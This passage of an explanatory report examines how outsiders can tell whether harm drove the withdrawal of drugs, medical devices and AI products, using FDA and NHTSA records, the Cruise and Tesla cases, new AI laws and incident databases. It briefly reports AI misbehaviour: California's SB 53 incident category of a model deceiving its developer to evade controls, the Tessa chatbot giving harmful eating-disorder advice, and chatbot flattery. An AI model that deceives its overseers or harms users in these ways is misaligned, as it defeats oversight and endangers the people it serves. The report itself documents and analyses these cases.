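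The manufacturers' reasons were often mixed. Some drugs lost sales because doctors preferred newer ones, perhaps partly because the newer ones had fewer side effects. Bindel and Seifert accept that it can be impossible to identify the exact reason in such cases. Manufacturers often gave no reason, as with iopanoic acid, a diagnostic drug. Other reasons had nothing to do with harm to patients or with sales. For example, the maker of the anaesthetic thiopental stopped supplying it because American prisons were using it in executions.

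Doxylamine, taken for nausea in pregnancy, is a harder case. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 amid lawsuits over claims that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support those claims, and the drug returned in 2013. An outsider who correctly attributed the withdrawal to fear of harm in 1983 would still have been wrong to conclude that the drug was harmful.

These lists can't show how often drugs are removed because of harm. Bindel and Seifert compiled theirs largely from sources that track drugs removed over safety or effectiveness, so it probably underrepresents ordinary commercial removals. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) also searched mainly sources that record harm, and they excluded 75 of the 644 withdrawn products they found because the companies had withdrawn them for commercial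 reasons.

Their review is more useful for testing two common arguments that harm was not involved. One is that the product is still on sale elsewhere. Of the 462 products withdrawn because of suspected side effects, 179 (39%) were withdrawn in only one country, and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. The other is that complaints had existed for years before the company acted. The typical gap between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years, though it was three for drugs launched after 1960.

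A US regulation, 21 CFR 314.161, requires the FDA to determine whether a manufacturer stopped selling a drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness. The FDA must do this before it approves a generic copy of a withdrawn drug, when it has already approved copies, and whenever somebody petitions for an answer. Petitioners must submit all the evidence they have about the reason. The rule exists because a company that wants to sell a generic must refer to an original on the FDA's list of approved drugs, and without a check it could bring back a drug that the first manufacturer had dropped as dangerous.

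The FDA checks the manufacturer's explanation by going through its own files and looking for reports of harm. If it decides that the reason was safety or effectiveness, it publishes a notice and takes the drug off the list, which blocks new copies. Otherwise, the drug keeps its approval, and the manufacturer can bring it back fairly easily. The FDA therefore gives a public answer to almost exactly the question that outsiders ask about AI products, and rival companies have a financial reason to request it. But the answer is yes or no, which suits mixed reasons badly, and a "no" means only that the FDA found no sign of a safety reason, so someone at the company may still have had one.

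Under Directive 2012/26/EU, a company that stops selling a drug in the EU, even temporarily, must tell the authorities why. It must declare whether it acted because the drug is harmful, does not work, has risks that outweigh its benefits, or does not contain the ingredients stated on its label. If it withdraws the drug outside the EU on any of these grounds, it must report that too. The declaration still depends on the company's honesty, but a company that withdrew a drug because it was harmful cannot simply cite falling sales, since it must either admit the harm or make a false statement to a regulator.

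### What carries over to AI products

AI companies probably leave things out of their explanations too. Drug companies left out about 85% of the FDA's safety points, even though the FDA had the whole list and could have contradicted them in private. AI companies have similar motives, and their explanations usually have no reader in the FDA's position.

Drug records, including the 85% figure, can't show how often harm contributes to AI withdrawals. Lurie and colleagues started with drugs to which a regulator had already objected and asked how much of those objections the companies passed on. An outsider looking at an AI withdrawal has to start with what the company wrote and work out whether there was a problem at all.

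Much of what makes drug records useful has no close equivalent in AI. A drug is a fixed substance that people take in measured doses, so researchers can check whether more of it does more harm. Chatbot use has no agreed dose, since an hour of coding help and an hour of talk about suicide are different exposures, and the company may change the model in between without changing its name. Drug regulators also have trials that compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. OpenAI's published safety scores measure how its models reply to test conversations, not what happens to people afterwards.

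The largest gap is that AI has no standing regulator that assesses every product and publishes its objections. Without that independent list, nobody can count how many of an AI company's reasons reached the public. The European declaration is easier to apply to AI. A journalist, customer or legislator can ask a company whether harm, or the risk of it, affected its decision to withdraw a model, or the scope or timing of the withdrawal. The company can refuse, but usage figures alone would not answer this question.

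## Recall and incident reports required by law

Some AI products have a regulator. In the United States, software that reads X-rays is a medical device, and software that drives a car counts as vehicle equipment. A company that recalls such a product must tell a government agency what went wrong, usually within days, and can face prosecution if its account is false. Outsiders can then compare that account, which is dated, with the company's public explanation. These older rules mostly don't apply to chatbots. Newer AI laws cover some chatbots, but companies send the required reports to officials, not to the public.

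### Recalls and market withdrawals

eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the FDA's rules on drugs and devices, defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action against. A "market withdrawal" involves no violation, or one too minor for legal action. The standard example is normal stock rotation. A company that announces a market withdrawal is therefore implying that nothing was seriously wrong with its product.

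The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that a removal counts as a recall only if the agency finds that the product breaks the law. A company that believes it is making a market withdrawal should consult the FDA if complaints or injuries suggest a fault. Until the FDA decides, the company chooses what to call the removal.

A recall can be a correction, such as a repair, an adjustment or a new label, that doesn't remove the product. A software update can therefore be a recall even if every customer keeps using the device. Many recalls of AI products leave the product in use, so counting recalls does not show how many products were withdrawn.

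The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is:

- Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the harm may be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is only a remote possibility.
- Class III means that harm is unlikely.

The FDA assigns each recall a class regardless of what the company has said about the risk, which makes the class useful to outsiders. A Class III recall shows that the product broke a rule, but not that it put anyone in danger.

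Companies describe almost all recalls as voluntary. This is legally accurate, but outsiders can learn very little from it. The FDA calls a recall an alternative to taking the company to court. In urgent cases the agency requests a recall, and it can order one for a device if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm. A recall still counts as voluntary if the company starts it the day before it expects such an order.

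Device makers must report a removal or correction within 10 working days of starting it if its purpose is to reduce a health risk or to fix a violation that may pose one. According to the eCFR, the report must describe the events that led to the action, list any injuries and include copies of what the company told its customers. Outsiders can request the report, which the FDA redacts much as it does its rejection letters. The company may deny that the report is an admission that its device hurt anyone, which makes a candid report less risky if injured users sue.

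Market withdrawals are exempt from this reporting, and so are improvements that do not reduce a health risk. But the company must still record what it did and why it did not report it, and a designated person must review that justification. The company must keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life, and FDA staff may read and copy it. The public does not see these records, but the company has to state in writing, at the time, whether safety was the reason. Chatbot makers have no comparable duty when they retire a model.

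### What a vehicle defect report contains

Car makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under a regulation known as Part 573. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives them five working days to report after they or the agency determine that a defect affects safety. Three parts of the report relate to the company's reasons for a recall.

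First, the company must describe the defect and the danger it creates, and say how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it left out. An outsider can use that comparison to check the scope of the recall, since a narrow recall makes sense only if the other vehicles lack the defect.

The report then lists the main events that led the company to its conclusion, including warranty claims and field reports, with the dates it received them. This chronology is usually the most informative part for an outsider, because it shows how long the company had known about a problem and who raised it. For example, in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, which concerns driverless cars that braked unexpectedly, the chronology begins with the start of an NHTSA investigation on 12 December 2022, more than a year before the recall.

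The remedy is the company's plan for fixing the fault, and it shows what the company thinks caused it. If a company blames drivers for misusing a feature but rewrites the software, its engineers evidently thought the software could be improved.

The deadline runs from when the company determines that a defect affects safety, and the company has some control over when it does so. A report can therefore be on time even if the company spent months deciding. The company also writes the chronology itself, although a false one can be a crime.

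### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices and a database of recalls, so researchers can match one against the other. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) did this for 950 devices in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). These recalls came to 182 events because each pairing of a device and a recall number was counted separately.

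Of the 182 events, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, 44 a delay or loss of function, and 27 physical or biochemical hazards. Seventy-nine (43%) happened within a year of the FDA clearing the device, about double the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k). That route does not require companies to test a device on patients first.

Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Recalls were more strongly linked to ownership, with publicly traded companies making 53% of the devices but accounting for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that listed companies sell more units, so faults come to light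 sooner, and have more staff to report them. Listed companies also disclosed more of the FDA's refusals to review their drugs. A company with many recalls may therefore be either more careless than its rivals or more open about faults.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Other researchers who matched the same kinds of record got similar but not identical totals:

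| Study | Devices examined | Devices with a recall | Recalls counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | 162 |

The most recent of these studies casts some doubt on the importance of validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Before adjustment, companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped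 almost completely. Devices whose records did not show whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with one, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of higher risk because they set their bar at an 80% probability, but a stricter standard would leave it unproven.

The clearest difference was that companies recalled 2% of pure software and 12% of software built into a machine. Some "AI recalls" are thus about batteries, locks or chemicals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of its 113 recalls to software, but its examples also include a faulty locking mechanism that prevented scans.

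Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier signs of trouble in the FDA's database of injury and malfunction reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 21 of the 77 devices that appeared in either source (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither (2.7%). Devices with a report were therefore about ten times as likely to have been recalled, though some of the European notices probably announced the same corrective action as the recall. About half of the recalled devices had no report in either source, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that a product was safe.

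Even an official record may leave out the cause. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports the recorded causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), but another 37 (23%) were listed as still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of recalls for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. The causes come mainly from the manufacturers, and the FDA checks that their reasoning makes sense.

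Like the lists of withdrawn drugs, these studies can't show how often harm leads companies to drop a product. They miss any device that a company discontinued without a recall, and Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls.

### Cruise: a crash, a "pause" and a closure

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). The car braked hard but still ran her over, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

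The next day, Cruise met several regulators, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later wrote in its suspension order (California DMV, 2023) that the video Cruise showed at that meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

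On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The grounds listed in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

Two days later Cruise announced that it was pausing its driverless cars everywhere. The suspension had already taken them off the road in California, but Cruise also ran them in Texas and Arizona. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to NHTSA on 2 November, explains the pause in two ways. In discussing risk, Cruise wrote that it had "proactively paused" the fleet to allow time to study the problem. In the chronology it gave three reasons: its calculation that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million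 to 100 million miles; "the recent decision by the California DMV"; and a wish to improve trust in the places where it operated.

All three reasons go back to the same crash, so the pause clearly had a safety-relevant cause. But "proactively" is misleading, because an order had just closed the company's largest market. NHTSA was also looking into Cruise by then. It recorded that it had received two reports of pedestrian crashes, which a standing order requires companies to file, and had found two public reports of Cruise cars getting too close to people in crosswalks.

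The standard recall form leaves out most of this. In Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), dated 7 November, the company repeated the phrase "proactively paused" and entered no cause for the defect. The chronology stops at 23 October, the day before the suspension, and continues in an attachment. Outsiders using these records should always open the attachments.

Cruise described the recall as voluntary and made "in an abundance of caution". It had used almost the same words for an earlier recall, calling its filing a "voluntary report" after one of its cars hit a city bus in March 2023. The dates suggest that Cruise had less choice in the pedestrian case. It finished estimating the risk on Thursday 26 October and filed on Thursday 2 November, five working days later. If that estimate amounted to a finding that the defect affected safety, the law required Cruise to file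 a report by 2 November.

Cruise's recall covered 950 copies of the software, and the remedy was an update that would have kept the car still. Cruise had never sold its cars, so it had no owners to notify. A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers has no outside owners either. In such cases, a public filing may be the only notice outsiders receive.

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, filed the day after the crash, left out the dragging, although the agency had asked for a description of events after the impact. A second report, 10 days after the crash, did not correct this. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), which also says that Cruise employees had tried to show NHTSA the whole video. Technical trouble stopped the crucial part from playing, and they handed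 over a full copy the same day. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

On 10 December 2024, less than a month after that agreement, GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and did not mention the crash.

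GM's explanation is believable on its own. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless-car venture, Argo AI, without any comparable accident. But the crash had worsened both of the problems GM cited. Cruise's driverless service had been shut for over a year, earning nothing from rides while its main rival, Waymo, kept expanding. Without the crash, GM might still have given up eventually, but probably not in December 2024. If so, harm was one reason for the timing of the closure, and GM's statement was true but incomplete. The official records show that the crash has to be part of the explanation, but they cannot prove that it affected the timing, because they deal with the crash and the reports about it, and no regulator asked GM to explain why it was leaving the business.

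### Tesla: the end of Autopilot as a standard feature

In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance package, with new cars in the United States and Canada. The cars still came with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Buyers who wanted the car to steer itself within a lane now needed the more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla was about to offer only by monthly subscription.

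The obvious commercial explanation is that Tesla wanted more Full Self-Driving subscribers, and taking a free alternative away from new buyers is a simple way to get them. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, also had a strong reason to want more subscribers, since one of the targets in the pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025 is 10 million active subscriptions.

California's records show a second pressure on Tesla. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because the cars needed a driver's constant attention. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge agreed that the marketing was deceptive. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a penalty that included a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to avoid the suspension by changing its marketing. Tesla dropped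 Autopilot the following month. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep its licence.

The case concerns safety, since drivers who overestimate a system may stop watching the road, and its timing makes it a likely reason Tesla dropped the Autopilot name. It explains less well why Tesla also removed the steering function, and why the change applied across the US and Canada. The DMV objected to the feature's name, so Tesla could have satisfied it by keeping the function under a plainer one, and California's ruling did not require any change in Canada or the other 49 states. The subscription motive explains both the loss of the function and the wider scope. Most likely, the DMV's case led Tesla to drop the name when it did, and the wish to sell subscriptions led it to remove the steering function as well.

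Owners of existing cars kept Autopilot. If Tesla or its regulators had thought it too dangerous to use, they would have had more reason to act on the millions of cars already on the road than on new ones.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added warnings but kept the feature. NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot since 2021, and Tesla wrote in its recall report that it disagreed with the agency's analysis but would carry out a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation. A recall described as voluntary can therefore still be a response to pressure from a regulator. Safety concerns about Autopilot were on record long before Tesla removed it in 2026, but the concern that led to the 2023 update was not necessarily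 a reason for the removal.

### What the new AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act takes the terms "recall" and "withdrawal" from product safety but gives them its own definitions. Under Article 3(16), a recall is any measure meant to get an AI system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Under Article 3(17), a withdrawal is a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a model for existing business customers would therefore be closer to a recall than a withdrawal, whatever the company called it.

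Article 20 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and the organisations using it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 73 separately requires providers to report any serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

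The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Outsiders therefore need to know which date applies to a system before they can conclude anything from a missing report.

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, started earlier. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must still report, but their deadline is vaguer. The Commission has been able to fine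 these providers since August 2026.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
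- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot gave one user fatal medical advice, the death would not normally meet any of these definitions, but it could count as a serious incident in Europe if there was good reason to think the model had led to it.

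New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report under it.

| Law | Deadline for the report | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
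| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

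None of these laws requires a company to explain a withdrawal to the public. They usually require a report only after a serious incident, whether or not the company withdraws anything. The main exception is Article 20, which requires a company to report the withdrawal of a faulty high-risk system, but only to business partners and, if there is a danger, to the authorities.

The reports are also mostly confidential. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but it would not let an outsider connect an incident to a particular model. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California, so an outsider with evidence can send it to officials who may have the company's own account.

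SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A company could break that rule by denying such a risk while withdrawing a model because of it. Saying less is safer, as it is under American securities law, because a company that cited only low usage would have made no statement about catastrophic risk.

### Withdrawals that leave no public record

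The absence of a report is informative only where the law would have required one that outsiders could see. If a company stops selling an AI device for reading scans and no recall appears in the FDA's database, that is modest evidence that safety was not the reason, though the company may have labelled the action a market withdrawal. An outsider learns nothing from the absence of a recall when a company retires a chatbot model, because none would have appeared even if the reason was safety.

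Most AI withdrawals are of this second kind. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a medical device, and the harms people most often attribute to chatbots, such as bad advice, flattery or emotional dependence, seldom reach the thresholds in California or New York. In Europe, such harm may lead to a report if it is serious enough, but the report goes to officials.

Rollbacks are especially hard to trace. A company can carry one out within hours from its own computers, and users may notice only that the answers have changed. A carmaker that made an equivalent software change to fix a safety fault would have to file a public defect report. The new laws may not cover smaller companies at all, because both American statutes apply only to developers of very large models. Their strictest duties apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

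Cancellations leave even less of a public record. The FDA's rules have a separate term, stock recovery, for products that never left the company's control, and makers do not have to report these. An AI company that finds a dangerous fault in testing and quietly drops the product has arguably done what the public would want, but in most cases it has no duty to warn a rival that is about to release a product with the same fault.

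## What AI incident databases record about withdrawals

For a chatbot or an image generator, the closest thing to a public file is an entry in an incident database, which collects reported harms and failures involving AI systems, mostly from news stories. Researchers have used three of these databases to study how often and why organisations withdraw AI systems. Harm was the main reason they found, partly because harm is what gets a case into a database.

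### How the databases collect cases

Human editors decide what goes into the AI Incident Database. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Every incident needs at least one published report. If a company retires a model for lack of users and nobody alleges harm, the editors don't record the withdrawal. A known danger does not count as an incident until it leads to an alleged harm or near harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, describe a backlog of cases that did not meet the definition, which editors now file separately as "issues".

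The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository relies on contributions from the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built its AI Incidents Monitor for policymakers, and it collects incidents and hazards from news media worldwide in near real time.

| Database | Where cases come from | What it holds on the company's response |
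| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | News reports, legal documents and other public sources, checked by editors | Whatever the linked reports mention, plus a statement if the company submits one |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public reports, gathered by contributors | A "Response" field, with entries such as public apology, policy review or system suspension |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Global news media | A record of mitigation actions |

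None of these fields is for the company's reasons. Readers have to look for those in the linked articles, which give a reason only if the company stated one or a journalist found one.

The AI Incident Database invites companies to submit their own accounts, which it describes as opportunities to "simultaneously benefit society and corporate interests". One of its examples comes from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in July 2016. In its statement, Knightscope said its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles. Such statements can add technical detail, but companies write them with the same motives as release notes.

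The AI Incident Database's guide for editors includes a check that the AI "passes the but-for test", meaning that the harm would not have happened without the AI. The test covers only what caused the harm, so an entry can pass it without establishing whether the harm was a reason for a withdrawal.

### One entry: ChatGPT in Italy

In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, opened an investigation and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy but maintained that it complied with European data protection law. Popchanovska and colleagues took these details from an article linked to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

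The entry shows that OpenAI withdrew the product from one country after a regulator's order. OpenAI would almost certainly not have blocked Italy that day without the order, so the order was an actual reason for the withdrawal. The order followed the exposure of personal data, so the withdrawal very probably had a safety-relevant cause. An outsider can be this confident only because the regulator acted in public. If OpenAI had quietly left Italy and cited costs, editors might still have recorded the breach, but they would have had no grounds for linking it to the withdrawal.

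A reader could not tell from the article alone whether the withdrawal was temporary or permanent. Popchanovska and colleagues learned from a separate record in the OECD's monitor that OpenAI had fixed several of the violations the authority had identified and resumed the service that spring. It is also unclear from the entry whether OpenAI had broken the law, since the authority was still investigating.

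### Counting abandoned systems

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out why organisations abandon AI systems. The study began with all 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository on 18 October 2025.

1. They searched the "Response" field for 13 words, including "suspension", "withdrawal", "scrapped" and "removal". This produced 143 entries.
2. The lead researcher read those entries and the coverage linked to them, and excluded 52. Some did not involve an AI system. In others the organisation had only modified the system, or had later brought it back.
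3. The remaining 91 were genuine abandonments, dating from 2016 to 2025. Organisations had already released the system in 77 of them.
4. The researcher then noted which of six kinds of factor had reportedly contributed to each decision. A case could have several.

Incident databases mostly cover released systems, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or manage AI, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 who qualified described 12 projects their organisations had abandoned.

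| Factor | AIAAIC cases (of 91) | Surveyed projects (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff or critics | 48 (53%) | 6 (50%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 (42%) | 1 (8%) |
| Development problems, such as poor performance | 26 (29%) | 11 (92%) |
| Resource constraints | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3 (3%) | 8 (67%) |

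Some figures in the paper's summary table differ from those in its text. The table gives 10 AIAAIC cases for organisational dynamics and the text gives 3, with smaller differences for three other factors. The pattern is the same with either set of figures.

Harm contributed to nine in ten abandonments according to the first column and a quarter according to the second. Neither number is a good estimate for AI withdrawals in general. Eleven of the 12 surveyed projects were cancelled before release, and a system that has no users yet has had little chance to hurt anyone. The sample is also so small that, even if Chappidi and Singh had drawn it at random, the true share with ethical concerns could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 53%.

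The survey is more useful for showing what outsiders miss. People inside an organisation know things that journalists usually don't, such as when a project has lost its sponsor or when buying a tool would be cheaper than building one. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge that external reports may lack this information. The 4 and 3 in the AIAAIC column are therefore best read as minimums, since some of the 81 systems that drew ethical criticism were probably also expensive or unpopular inside the organisation.

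"Ethical concerns" also covers more than harm from how a system behaves, since it includes job losses and environmental damage. A concern that critics raised in public may not be why the organisation withdrew the system. The AIAAIC Repository documents harms and controversies, so almost any system in it will have attracted some ethical criticism before its owner dropped it.

The search also missed some withdrawals. "Rollback" and "retired" were not among the 13 search words, and the study excluded temporary and partial withdrawals. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the rest of the product. The study counts neither case as an abandonment.

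One of the study's own examples shows why an outsider should check the original statement. Stanford University took the public demonstration of Alpaca, a language model, offline in March 2023. The Register reported this under the headline "Stanford takes costly, risky Alpaca AI model offline" and quoted a Stanford spokesperson who cited both hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Chappidi and Singh cite that story, but they write that the spokesperson discussed only the cost of maintaining Alpaca, although critics had objected to its misinformation. Their account leaves out the safety-related part of Stanford's explanation.

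### How selection inflates the share of safety withdrawals

Suppose companies withdraw 1,000 AI products in a year, and harm is a reason in 100 cases (10%). News coverage of the harm brings 60 of those 100 into a database. Of the other 900 withdrawals, 18 (2%) are also recorded, perhaps because critics had attacked the product over something that did not affect the decision. The database contains 78 withdrawals, and harm was a reason for 60 of them (77%). Someone who took the database as representative would overstate the share of withdrawals involving harm almost eightfold, even though every entry was accurate.

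The size of this selection bias depends on how much more likely a safety-driven withdrawal is to enter the database than any other withdrawal. In the example, the probabilities are 60% and 2%, so the ratio is 30. Multiplying the true odds of 100 to 900 by 30 gives the odds in the database, 60 to 18.

The calculation also works backwards. In Chappidi and Singh's sample, ethical concerns figured in 81 cases and not in the other 10, so the odds are 8.1 to 1. If we generously assume that every one of those concerns was an actual reason, the true share of such withdrawals depends on the ratio as follows:

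| How much likelier the database is to include them | True share of all withdrawals |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 89% |
| 10 times | 45% |
| 30 times | 21% |
| 100 times | 7% |

Chappidi and Singh did not measure this ratio, and it could easily be large, so their 89% is compatible with harm causing most withdrawals or very few. A researcher could measure part of the ratio by using a company's release notes to list every model it has retired, then checking how many have an entry in an incident database. That would show how often the database records withdrawals with a commercial explanation, but not how many of those explanations were complete.

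Incident databases also miss some withdrawals made for safety reasons. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 safety-driven withdrawals never reach the database, because the company acted before any journalist noticed the problem or because nobody connected the problem to the withdrawal.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Chappidi and Singh built on *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), which examined 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon a harmful algorithm. Johnson's team went through every case then posted in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a smaller Latin American collection, and added others from web searches and conversations with experts. When the study was written, 24 of the 40 algorithms had been abandoned in at least one place.

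They divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- In discovery, the public learns that the system exists or that it causes harm.
- In diagnosis, critics gather evidence, for example by testing the system or requesting public records.
- In dissemination, they spread their findings through the press, social media or protests.
- In dialogue, the system's owner answers its critics, or avoids answering them.
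- In the decision phase, the owner or an authority chooses to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone.
- "Death" covers what follows, including any compensation and any return of the technology elsewhere.

Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, went through several of these phases. Shortly after the association fired its hotline staff, activists posted that Tessa was giving harmful advice. When one user described her experience on Instagram, the association's vice-president of communications accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users objected. The association later dropped the chatbot. Given this order of events, the advice or the outcry over it was probably a reason for the withdrawal, but it is unclear how much the dispute over the hotline staff contributed.

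Most of the 24 organisations abandoned their systems by choice, not because a court or a new law forced them to. Relatively few explained why in public, and those that did often named harm as a primary reason. Drug companies, by contrast, usually left the regulator's safety objections out of their press releases. The difference probably has much to do with Johnson and colleagues looking only for systems that critics had already attacked as harmful. Crisis communication theory suggests that an organisation accused of harm will address the accusation.

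Johnson and colleagues worked from public sources, and they suspect that organisations had further reasons for abandoning algorithms, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. Their study excludes purely commercial withdrawals because they define abandonment as a decision to stop using an algorithm due to its harms or potential harms.

The figure of 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for such campaigns either, because the researchers chose cases that covered different fields and had good documentation, and they counted a system as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. PredPol, which sold crime prediction software, counts as abandoned because some police departments cancelled their contracts. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and it still had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

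### What counts as a restriction or a denial

Popchanovska and colleagues studied a much larger set of 9,705 entries from all three databases. For each entry, they had a language model read one article, usually the first one linked, and list the actions anyone took in response to the incident. The model found no actions in 2,803 articles. It then sorted the actions in 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types, assigning up to five labels per entry and 23,994 in total.

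Depending on the database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of the classified entries have a label for restricting a system, one of its features or its use. In the AIAAIC Repository, even the lower figure would mean restrictions in about 16% of the entries that Popchanovska and colleagues imported, whereas Chappidi and Singh's search words matched only 7%. One explanation is that "restriction" covers much more than withdrawal. Popchanovska and colleagues illustrate it with OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems and to remind users to take breaks, though neither change withdrew a product.

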